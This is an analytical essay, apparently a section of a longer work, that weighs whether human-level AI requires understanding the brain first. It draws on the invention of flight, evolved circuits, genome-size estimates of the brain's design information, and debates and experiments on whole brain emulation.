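In the late nineteenth century, nobody knew how birds soared for long distances without flapping or how they steered without crashing, yet aeroplanes arrived soon afterwards. They did not flap and were far less energy-efficient than birds. Researchers still lack a comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping. Ford (2019), in the abstract of a talk on AI and flight, credits the Wright brothers with asking about lift, stability and turning, while earlier inventors were preoccupied with feathers.

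Kokotajlo also claims to know what determined the date of the first flight. He guessed that it depended mainly on engines' power-to-weight ratio, and found that the Wrights' engine came close to bird muscle. He then had a research assistant collect figures for other engines of the period. The ratio improved over time, and the first flight came at about the point where engines matched birds. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. But figures for many engines are missing, the weights for steam engines often include the whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle comes from a single species of bird. He gives reasons to think better data would not change the overall picture.

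Flying took more than a powerful engine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had an aircraft with a more powerful engine than the Wrights', but it crashed on both its attempts in 1903, the second nine days before the Wrights flew. Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, attributes the Wrights' success to control, which he says the sceptics of the time had missed. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliding inspired the Wrights, had died in a gliding accident in 1896 after more than 2,000 flights.

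Kokotajlo can accept all this, because his claim is only about the decade. If engines had just become good enough, we would expect several teams to be trying at once, and two were. But the dates fit equally well with the view that flight needed both power and control, and the two happened to mature together. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need a case in which good engines were available long before anyone had worked out control, but people invented the aeroplane only once.

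Kokotajlo's best argument is that surplus power makes the rest of the problem easier. He says even a crude rotor craft would fly if its engines were a hundred times as powerful for their weight. So ignorance of control could not have prevented flight forever, but it might have delayed it by ten or twenty years, which is a long time in a forecast. He calls the precedent weak evidence and would like to see a wider study of inventions with counterparts in nature.

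The Wrights did pay attention to birds. Lilienthal had published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation, and Brooks cites a biographer who says Wilbur Wright watched birds and concluded that they roll left or right by changing the angle of their wing tips. Designers still learn from flying animals, which Brooks says is why airliners have gained small upturned winglets in recent decades. He adds that no aeroplane can fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree.

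These are good examples of borrowing from nature, but they required little explanation of it. Wilbur could see what the wing tips did, and he did not have to know which muscles moved them or how the bird's brain decided when to move them. In Marr's terms, he copied part of the procedure but not the implementation. Brooks accepts that a machine may reach human-level intelligence without working much like a human, but he thinks builders should keep studying people because people are the only model they have.

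### Aeroplanes and the Moon

Pessimists can use the analogy with flight too. Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (around 2020) compares deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engines that made aeroplanes possible. He expects deep learning to transform the world as aeroplanes did. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon, which no aeroplane can reach, however much it is improved. Getting there takes rockets, which use different principles. We also don't know how strong gravity is in this analogy. If the real Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, chemical rockets would probably lack the power to put people in orbit.

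Brooks says he held the belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy illustrates his view more than it supports it. He has no explanation of why neural networks must fall short that compares with an engineer's explanation of why a propeller is useless in a vacuum. He also says that we don't know what the technology of human-level intelligence will look like, so it is hard to see how he can be so sure that it won't look like deep learning.

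He is more specific in his essay on super intelligence, where he estimates that AI lacks at least a hundred things as important as control was to flight. His example is a system that has to plan a hospital's dialysis ward, down to the boredom of people in the waiting area. The system must work as if nobody had ever designed such a ward, so it has no earlier examples to learn from. The ability to handle an unfamiliar task like this probably does satisfy the first half of Kokotajlo's test, since much intellectual work involves it. The state of neuroscience does not settle whether AI developers will soon achieve it.

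Even if Brooks is right about deep learning, the brain-first argument is not necessarily any stronger. Engineers relied on physics to send people to the Moon, and they had no natural example to study. A theory of intelligence might serve AI builders as physics served those engineers. The comparison is imperfect because nature does provide examples of intelligence, and builders would be foolish not to look at them.

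### Building by trial and adjustment

Byrnes's argument left open how builders can make something that they can recognise but cannot specify. Search and learning offer a way, because they find a working design by trial and adjustment and need only a test of whether one attempt is better than another. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a small example of search. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try 51, then 52, and so on. The thirty-first attempt is 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. One can find it this way without a theory that would have predicted it.

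Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He doubted that this would take more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and at his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years. But he preferred to write a simple "child machine" and educate it. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a way to fix it.

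Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He had tried teaching one such machine himself and did not consider the experiment really successful.

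The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls what Turing and Darwin both discovered "competence without comprehension". In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he points out that computers were once people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs, and that Turing realised a machine could do the same tasks without knowing what arithmetic is. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) takes the parallel from a critic of Darwin, who wrote in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, a maker could build a flawless machine with no idea how to build one.

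A calculator does not comprehend arithmetic, but its designers do, so it is not an example of building something without understanding it. Natural selection has no designer and involves no understanding, yet it produced the human brain and, with it, human-level intelligence. Darwin's case is therefore the one that bears on the brain-first argument. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett goes further and describes comprehension as an effect of many competences rather than their source. If he is right, builders who kept adding competences might end up with a machine that comprehends without setting out to make one.

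People can also run a process like natural selection on purpose. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) did this with a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be set from a computer. He used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The cells react within nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times longer. Thompson gave the circuit no clock to measure the tones by, and many people thought the task could not be done.

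A computer started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each onto the real chip, fed in ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. It then kept the best configuration, made 49 new ones by recombining the better scorers and flipping two or three bits at random, and repeated the process. None of the first 50 circuits showed any ability at the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best circuit did it without visible error. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

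There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ ways to set 1,800 bits, a number with 542 digits, but the computer ran only about 250,000 tests in 5,000 generations. Koch got ten million years by assuming that investigators must work through the possible groupings of a system's parts. A search can skip nearly all the possibilities as long as slightly better designs get slightly better scores, which guide it in the right direction.

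Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones affected performance, and narrowed the working circuit down to 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he held them constant. He suspected that they acted through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The logic gates behaved as amplifiers in a tangle of feedback loops rather than performing logic. After further study, he could explain how the circuit reached a steady output, but he did not identify the physical effect that kept time. Byrnes uses this circuit to suggest the difficulties neuroscientists may face.

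The experiment did require some understanding of the task, though not of the solution. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored circuits only on whether their output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, failed. He also had to calibrate the scoring so that a circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned nothing, because otherwise the search got stuck on such circuits. The finished circuit was sensitive to its surroundings. It worked over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved but became unreliable when the chip was hotter or colder. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, although another hundred generations of evolution there restored perfect performance.

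Thompson's circuit and the brain both show that a design can work even if nobody understands it. The circuit is much less useful for estimating how much effort a search for human-level AI would take, or when it would succeed. Each of Thompson's tests took five seconds. If each had taken a day, as a fair test of whether an AI can plan an experiment might, running 250,000 of them one after another would have taken almost 700 years. Builders can run tests in parallel, and the usual way of training a neural network makes much better use of each trial because it calculates which way to adjust each weight instead of changing bits at random. But human-level AI is far harder to achieve than a circuit that tells two tones apart, and nobody can work out from a circuit of 32 cells how fast the number of trials grows with the difficulty of the task.

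The sceptic in Kokotajlo's imagined debate uses evolution to estimate the work required, citing billions of generations of billions of individuals. Turing hoped to avoid most of that work because he thought a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so a programmer could easily write something like it and leave the rest to education. If the newborn brain instead contains a lot of evolved design, a builder may have to find much more before teaching can begin.

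## How much design information a brain contains

Kurzweil has argued that the genome limits how much evolved design a newborn brain can contain. A child inherits the results of evolution mainly as DNA, so evolution should contribute no more information to the brain than DNA can hold.

The blogger Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), works out how much that is. One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters. It takes two bits to pick out one of four, so the set holds 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (People carry two sets, one from each parent, but the two are nearly identical.)

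A complete list of the brain's connections would contain far more information than the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), so naming one takes about 37 bits. Naming the target of each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the genome's capacity. With the Allen Institute's figure of nearly 10¹⁵ synapses, that ratio would be about ten times larger.

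The DNA of the worm *C. elegans* could in principle list all the connections between its neurons. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection among its 302 neurons needs only about 91,000. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. Human DNA is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to hold rules for growing a brain instead. Such rules can be very short. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, though a brain wired that way would not be capable of much.

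Kurzweil's own figures for the genome are much lower than 775 megabytes. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, he estimated that it holds 23 million bytes of useful information, not counting repeated sequences. By 2010 his figure was 50 million bytes, which he described as the result of lossless compression, meaning that the whole genome could be recovered from it. But Dynomight reports that the best methods shorten a genome by only about 25 per cent, to roughly 580 megabytes, unless they can look up shared stretches in a reference copy.

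There are better reasons for a low figure. Malmesbury, in *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, estimates that natural selection maintains only about a tenth of our DNA, which would be 78 megabytes in one set of chromosomes. The post also cites the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who estimated in the 1960s that our ancestors had gained about 0.2 bits a year since the Cambrian. Over 540 million years, that is about 13 megabytes. Dynomight guesses that one could remove 75 to 98 per cent of a person's DNA and still get the same person, which would leave about 30 to 375 megabytes across both sets. (Dynomight's published range is twice as high because it counts the two bits per letter twice.) Kurzweil's numbers are therefore reasonable guesses about how much DNA matters. All of these figures cover the whole body as well as the brain.

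### What the genome leaves out

In August 2010 Kurzweil and the biologist P. Z. Myers quarreled over the argument after Myers read a press report of one of Kurzweil's talks. Neither thought anyone could work out the brain's design by reading DNA. Kurzweil said he was answering people who believed a machine comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code.

In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers objected that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later steps keep adding more. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not show how much information it takes to make an operating system, a computer game and Microsoft Word.

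Myers is right about the finished brain, since an adult knows things that no genome contains. But programmers supplied the information in Word, and it matters what supplies the corresponding information to a brain. One of Malmesbury's commenters considers whether growth could supply it, and compares an embryo to *Minecraft*, which generates a landscape from a short seed number. A player who wants a particular useful arrangement at a particular spot may have to try around 2¹⁰⁰ seeds if the arrangement takes 100 bits to describe. A complicated way of unpacking a seed produces variety, but it doesn't make the results useful.

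Learning does add useful information, and the commenter points out that the code for training a neural network is likewise much smaller than the trained network. An AI builder can use learning too, so the builder does not have to design the information that a brain gets from experience. Much the same applies to Myers's argument about pyramidal neurons, a common cell type in the cortex. He says each is as unique as a snowflake, with differences that matter but are not in the genome. If so, the differences must come from chance or from the cell's surroundings, including the animal's experience. A computer can generate random numbers, and a builder can give it experience.

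The cell that reads the DNA is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) explains that a gene-regulating protein may switch a gene on in one type of cell and suppress it in another, depending on which other regulatory proteins are present. The cell therefore determines much of what a stretch of DNA does, so even a short stretch can have a complicated effect.

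The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends on the programming language. A genome is like a program in a language that has all of a cell's chemistry built in, and a programmer would have to write a substitute for any of that chemistry the design relies on. Malmesbury's commenters disagree about how much this adds. One would be surprised if it added more than 10 megabytes, while another thinks a description of a human in ordinary code would be very large, but neither has a measurement. Most of a cell's chemistry does the same work in a liver as in a brain, so a builder who only wants the brain's abilities can probably leave much of it out.

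In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella agrees more with Myers than with Kurzweil but finds Myers too harsh. He rejects the idea of a brain "prior to" its interaction with the environment. The visual cortex, for example, needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language. He also doubts Kurzweil's claim that the cortex is mostly one module repeated about a billion times, because each copy may connect to the rest of the brain in a new and meaningful way.

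This makes the genome a poor guide to how hard it is to explain an adult brain, which Kurzweil hoped to do within two decades. It is less of a problem for using the genome as a limit on what a builder must design. A child learns to see and speak from surroundings that contain no plan for a brain, and a builder could supply similar surroundings. The genome would be a less reliable limit if the developing brain needs very particular experiences in a particular order, because someone would then have to find out what they are.

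### Passing a network through a bottleneck

Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the "genomic bottleneck". He thinks the rules that pass through it specify much more than a general ability to learn. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

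In his view, evolution extracts regularities from the world over generations, and learning does so within one life. Training an artificial network from random weights has to do the work of both, so comparing it with a single childhood is misleading.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and three colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can hold useful abilities. They used a large neural network to perform the task and a much smaller one to generate the large one's connections. Given the labels of two neurons in the large network, the small network output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate the whole network one connection at a time. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to imitate the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated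 the cycle. For handwritten digits, they ran the cycle 500 times.

| Task | Compression | Performance of the rebuilt network before any further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network, 10% for guessing) |
| The same digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for a fully trained network) |
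| Playing the video game *BeamRider* | 492-fold | Almost as good as after training, and still excellent at about 3,500-fold |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

In the digit task, fewer than 2,000 numbers replaced 636,010. Compression also seemed to make faulty ways of moving less likely. Without it, the simulated cheetah often learned to slide on its chin or back, whereas the compressed version ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters made gravity 50 per cent stronger.

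The results for learning were weaker. In the photograph task, the rebuilt networks started at a higher level but improved no faster than networks that started from random weights. A network rebuilt from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with no inheritance, though the photograph genome did help with learning to read house numbers. Human intelligence depends heavily on learning new things quickly, so this is a serious limit. The brain would also need compression of around 600,000-fold, far beyond anything in the table. When Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory considered whether AI would soon replicate natural abilities, Alexei Koulakov, one of the experimenters, said, "We haven't reached that level."

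The experiment does not support Zador's conclusion that only a machine structured similarly to a brain can match human abilities. It shows that a small set of rules can produce a capable network, and these networks recognise digits and play video games without closely resembling a brain. Zador's own argument is that what people call general intelligence is really a specialised set of human skills. He compares AI to a plane, which flies fast but cannot dive into water to catch a fish.

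### Short designs that are hard to find

The small networks in that experiment were short descriptions, but Shuvaev and colleagues found them only by training the large networks over and over. The length of a design is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find. There are 2 to the power of 400 million possible files of 50 megabytes, a number with about 120 million digits, and almost all of them are useless. A search doesn't have to try them all if partial successes can guide it, as they did for Thompson's evolved circuit, but we can't tell from the size of the file whether such guidance is possible.

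Malmesbury goes further and argues that people cannot build a butterfly because butterflies are too simple. The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself, repair its envelope and swim towards food, and its genome would fit on a floppy disk, whereas Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes. As several commenters object, the comparison is unfair because programmers rarely try to make software small. When they do, they can be very good at it; one complete shooting game takes up less than 100 kilobytes. Still, fitting many functions into few parts usually means giving each part several jobs, which makes a design harder to invent and understand.

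A short design can also be hard to understand. Thompson's circuit took only 225 bytes to describe, yet he could not fully explain it.

### Whether intelligence has a simple algorithm

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks, Michael Nielsen uses the genome to estimate how much people would have to understand. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, equivalent to about 25 million words of English, or 30 King James Bibles. He says one person might never understand all of it, but a group of specialists perhaps could.

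Nielsen's figure measures only the information needed to turn a chimpanzee's brain into a human one, and AI developers don't have a chimpanzee's brain to start from. He acknowledges that the key to intelligence may lie mostly in what the two species share, though he guesses that it doesn't.

He cites a 2000 experiment on newborn ferrets as evidence that a few principles might be enough. Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of orientations like the one in the visual cortex, though a messier one, and the ferrets could learn to respond to lights in different directions. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways, but the tests measured only crude vision.

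As a counterargument, Nielsen quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who held that intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". Minsky pointed to hundreds of brain regions with different structures and functions. Nielsen replies that common principles could produce different regions, much as gravity explains the movements of both comets and planets. This is possible, but he doesn't name the principles, and the evidence from ferrets applies only to the cortex.

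Nielsen prefers to work as if a simple algorithm exists, because optimists try more things. He does not expect anyone to find one that fits in a thousand lines of code. He likes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some of the advances might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

The economist Robin Hanson is suspicious of hopes for a simple algorithm. Conventional AI has to replace everything useful that a brain does, while brain emulation has to replace only what each kind of cell does for the brain. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson grants that although a brain cannot be simpler than its own cells, a good substitute for a brain could be simpler than a good substitute for a cell. But people would have to find a far simpler route to intelligence than evolution did, even though evolution always favored designs that needed fewer resources. The cells' complexity would also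 have to be hard to reduce. Hanson thinks this is unlikely. Where researchers have emulated early stages of sight and hearing, the cells' contribution looks fairly simple. People, however, perform a huge range of tasks, and a system that does them all may have to be complex even if each task is easy.

Hanson's comparison leaves out programs that learn. A learning program can be much simpler than the mind it produces, just as a genome is much smaller than a list of the brain's connections. His point about the range of human tasks then applies mainly to what the program must learn, and a builder needs to write only the part that learns. Hanson could still be right that this part is more complicated than a cell.

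### From bytes to years

The byte count contradicts the claim that human-level AI needs trillions of lines of code. At 50 characters a line, 50 megabytes is a million lines, and even 775 megabytes is under 16 million. Large teams write programs of that length. The total might be higher if a builder has to replace a lot of cell chemistry with code, but it would have to be many thousands of times higher to reach trillions.

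To predict a date from the amount of design information, a forecaster would also need to know how quickly people can find the right lines of code. Novella points out that decoding the last tenth of the genome was about as hard as decoding the first, so faster machines allowed the project to finish ahead of schedule. He expects understanding the brain to get harder as researchers progress, and we can't tell how much harder from the number of bytes.

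The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has instead estimated how many discoveries remain. According to *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016), a summary of his views published by AI Impacts, he estimates that we need to understand around 12 to 200 more regularities comparable to backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight in a neural network. He based this on "known unknowns and genome complexity", but the summary does not explain how he derived the numbers from them. If researchers found one regularity every two years, finding them all would take 24 to 400 years. His estimate also assumes that people must understand each regularity, but training might produce some of them without anyone identifying them.

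## Whether a brain could be copied without being understood

People would have to discover Bach's regularities before they could build a mind. Whole brain emulation seems to avoid most of that work, because engineers would copy a design that already works and run it on a computer. In an interview that Horgan published as *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compares emulation to moving a program from an old computer to a new one.

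Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that people could copy a brain without understanding the whole system, as long as they had a database of its low-level details and knew the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well but would probably invent an answer to a question about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. Anyone who wants to preserve a particular person therefore needs an emulation. The standard for human-level AI is lower, since a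 copy that could do a chemist's job would count even if it had lost the chemist's childhood memories.

| Step | What happens | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Technicians preserve a dead brain, slice it and photograph it finely enough to show every synapse | Which physical features affect the signals, so that the scan records them |
| Interpret the scan | Software traces the neurons and estimates the type and strength of each synapse | How the look and chemistry of a synapse relate to its effect |
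| Model each cell type | Researchers write equations for how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones | How cells of that type behave, and how their connections change with experience |
| Run | A computer updates all the cells together and connects them to a real or simulated body | What signals the senses supply and the muscles expect, and how to tell whether the copy works |

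The last column lists a lot of information, though none of it explains why the whole brain thinks. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a forum discussion of one plan for copying brains, considers a method that swells the tissue and labels its molecules with fluorescent tags. If the method fails, the most likely reason is that researchers can't tag enough of the proteins in the cells' membranes. They may still be able to infer some of the missing information from the shapes of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment on mouse cortex in which researchers measured synapses electrically, then photographed them, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

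Nobody knows how much detail the equations must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁸, which is 1,500 times the lowest estimate but more than 600 billion times too slow for the highest. The uncertainty is about biology, so building faster computers won't resolve it.

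### Lee and Hanson on what a copy can leave out

In 2011, after Hanson had described emulation on the podcast EconTalk, the writer Timothy B. Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that it would never work. Lee argues that a new computer can behave exactly like an old games console because people designed the console to a specification, so an engineer can ignore any hardware detail the specification leaves out. The brain evolved and has no specification, so anyone who models a neuron has to guess which details to keep. Lee expects the resulting small errors to grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the whole simulation goes wrong.

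The comparison with weather is weaker than it looks. A forecast fails if it puts a storm in the wrong place, even though the simulated storm may behave like a real one. One of Lee's commenters pointed out that a copied brain would also drift from the original, but that it hardly matters if the copy chooses porridge on a morning when the original would have chosen cornflakes. Lee's argument holds only if errors would stop the copy from working at all. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest tolerating any error smaller than the brain's own variation when it repeats a task.

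Hanson's reply, *Signal Mappers Decouple*, says that evolution did design brains, and designed them to process signals. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. It has vastly more physical properties than signals, and if those other properties interfered, any change in one would break the relation. Any signal processor must therefore keep its signals mostly separate from the rest of its physics, so someone copying it needs to reproduce only the signals. Hanson notes that brains keep working after a knock on the head, or moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemicals neurons use to signal. He also cites the 200,000 people who had artificial ears, none of which simulates ear tissue. He says a copy as capable as a person on mild drugs could do most jobs.

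Lee answered in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* that nobody had made an artificial ear by scanning a real one. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they built a new device to do a job they already understood. He is right, and this makes the ear a poor example of copying something without knowing what it does. Lee also thought that Hanson had changed his position, because identifying the brain's signals means understanding the brain in some detail. Hanson replied that he needed only "decent models of each cell type as a signal processor". The dispute is now much narrower, since both agree that a scan is not enough and that someone has to understand the cells.

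Lee's other example was protein folding. He wrote that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. But AlphaFold learned from proteins whose shapes were already known and does not simulate the physics of folding, so its success is weak evidence about whether a computer could simulate a brain cell by cell, and better evidence for methods based on search and learning.

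Hanson's claim about what any signal processor must do is also too strong. Thompson's evolved circuit processed signals, yet it apparently relied on stray physical effects and was sensitive to temperature. Evolution separates signals from other physical effects only when there is selection against mixing them. Brains have faced such selection because they have to work in many individuals through fevers, injuries and changes of diet, so they are probably less sensitive to stray physical effects than Thompson's chip. But their tolerance of many disturbances shows only that many details do not matter, not which ones a modeller can leave out.

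The physicist Richard Jones argued the opposite, that the basic unit of processing in a brain is the molecule. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson objects that one could say the same of bones and lungs, which people model successfully without tracking molecules. But he accepts that a scan would have to record a lot of chemistry.

### The complexity of one neuron

The dispute is partly about how simple a description of a single cell can be. In the simplest common model, a neuron adds up incoming current, slowly leaks charge, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. A computer needs only about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations to simulate each millisecond of this neuron's activity. Models that track the channels in the membrane need hundreds of operations or more than a thousand. Adding further detail requires dividing the cell into compartments, each with its own channels.

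In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured a neuron's complexity by finding how large an artificial neural network it takes to imitate one. They trained networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when a detailed simulation of a large cortical neuron would fire in response to given inputs. This took a network of five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

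Lee was therefore right that a neuron is nothing like a logic gate. But the result also supports Hanson, because the network reproduced the cell's signals without representing its membranes or channels, and nobody had to explain the rule it learned. If researchers could do the same with living cells, measurement might replace some of the understanding that emulation needs. That would be much harder, since Beniaguev and colleagues could feed their simulated cell any inputs they liked and had a perfect record of its response. Their study also could not reveal anything the original simulation had left out, and it did not cover how a neuron's connections change as an animal learns.

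### Worms and flies on a computer

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but not learn. A later model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and its body, and moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its makers checked their models of single cells against electrical recordings from only five neurons and inferred the rest from cells with similar roles. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms.

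A map of the worm's wiring leaves out much of how its neurons communicate. Experimenters stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded. Across more than 23,000 pairs, signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring. Some neurons release chemicals that affect other neurons without a synapse between them.

Flies have given better results. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of a fly's brain from the first complete wiring map of an adult, with over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed the simple leak-and-threshold rule. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map, and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether it excited or inhibited the next. They fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set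 it so that stimulating the sugar-tasting neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

They then tested the model's predictions about feeding and grooming the antennae against experiments on real flies, including experiments that switched particular neurons on or off. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 per cent of 164 predictions were correct. They also found, using the model, that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. These results are the best evidence so far for Hanson's view, because a very crude model of the cell was enough to make accurate predictions once the wiring was right.

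The fly model succeeded on feeding and grooming, which are short reactions to a stimulus, and researchers chose these circuits because they already knew them well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state, for example when it is hungry, and its connections do not change with experience. It is therefore not yet a test of learning, which human-level AI would need most, since a human worker who could not learn anything new would be of limited use.

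Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system from partial wiring maps, which did not show how strong the synapses were or how quickly the cells responded. To find these values, they trained the model to detect motion in film clips. Its neurons then developed known properties of real ones, such as responding to movement in a particular direction. But the method works only if someone knows what the circuit is for, and nobody can yet state a goal, such as detecting motion, for most of the human cortex.

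### Blue Brain and the problem of debugging

The neuroscientist Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project modelled cells in great detail but inferred most of their wiring, the opposite of the fly modellers' approach. Its largest recent model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Since no wiring map existed, the software placed realistic cell shapes in the tissue, connected cells whose branches came close together, and removed connections until their density matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled a living rat's, and it reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments.

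The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a cortex is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". The objection is serious because an animal's memories and skills presumably depend on which particular cells connect. In addition, many combinations of settings can produce the same overall activity, so a model can match the recordings for the wrong reasons and then fail in an untested situation. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped launch in 2013, ended ten years later without a simulated human brain.

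Dileep George, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks Blue Brain's approach cannot work. On the *Dileep George* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says that builders without a theory cannot debug the simulation when it goes wrong and can only add more detail. Large groups of simulated neurons easily produce rhythms, and a modeller can adjust these to match the brain's, but the match does not show that the model computes anything useful. He compares the project to modelling one transistor accurately and then guessing how to connect thousands of them into a microprocessor.

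That comparison depends heavily on the guessing. The group that copied the 6502 chip did not have to guess how its transistors connect, and their simulation worked. They needed no theory of how the chip adds numbers or decodes instructions, but they did need to know exactly what a transistor does, and their method relied on all the transistors doing much the same thing. Brains are harder to copy because their parts are less well understood and less alike.

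A modeller can also debug without a theory by comparing each part of the copy with the same part of a living brain. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, favours something like this. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), he complains that a 2007 white paper on emulation concentrated on recording structure and neglected how to work out what an unknown part does. He wants to divide the brain into pieces small enough that their inputs and outputs reveal what they do, as Ted Berger has done in designing prostheses for damaged brain tissue. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to see individual neurons fire, and they see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain like this. They hope instead to learn from small animals how structure determines function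 and apply those rules to larger ones.

Byrnes is more pessimistic in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He doubts that anyone will copy a brain without working out how it operates, and he expects any uploads to come from reverse engineering. His earlier point about neurons' side effects gives one reason for doubt, since a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for has no good way to decide which side effects to leave out. He is more cautious about the worm, noting in the discussion under his post that someone personally involved in trying to upload it still doesn't conclude that human uploads are far off.

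### What emulation still needs from brain science

The strict form of the brain-first argument does not apply to emulation, since no step requires an explanation of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Emulation still needs brain science, because Allen and Greaves were right that a scan is useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. For a human brain, that means knowing how each type of cell signals, how its connections change with learning, and which chemicals act outside the synapses. Researchers can collect much of this by repeating similar measurements on one cell type after another, which is easier to plan than discovering a theory. If the copy failed and nobody could record enough of a living brain to find the fault, researchers would need to understand the circuits as well.

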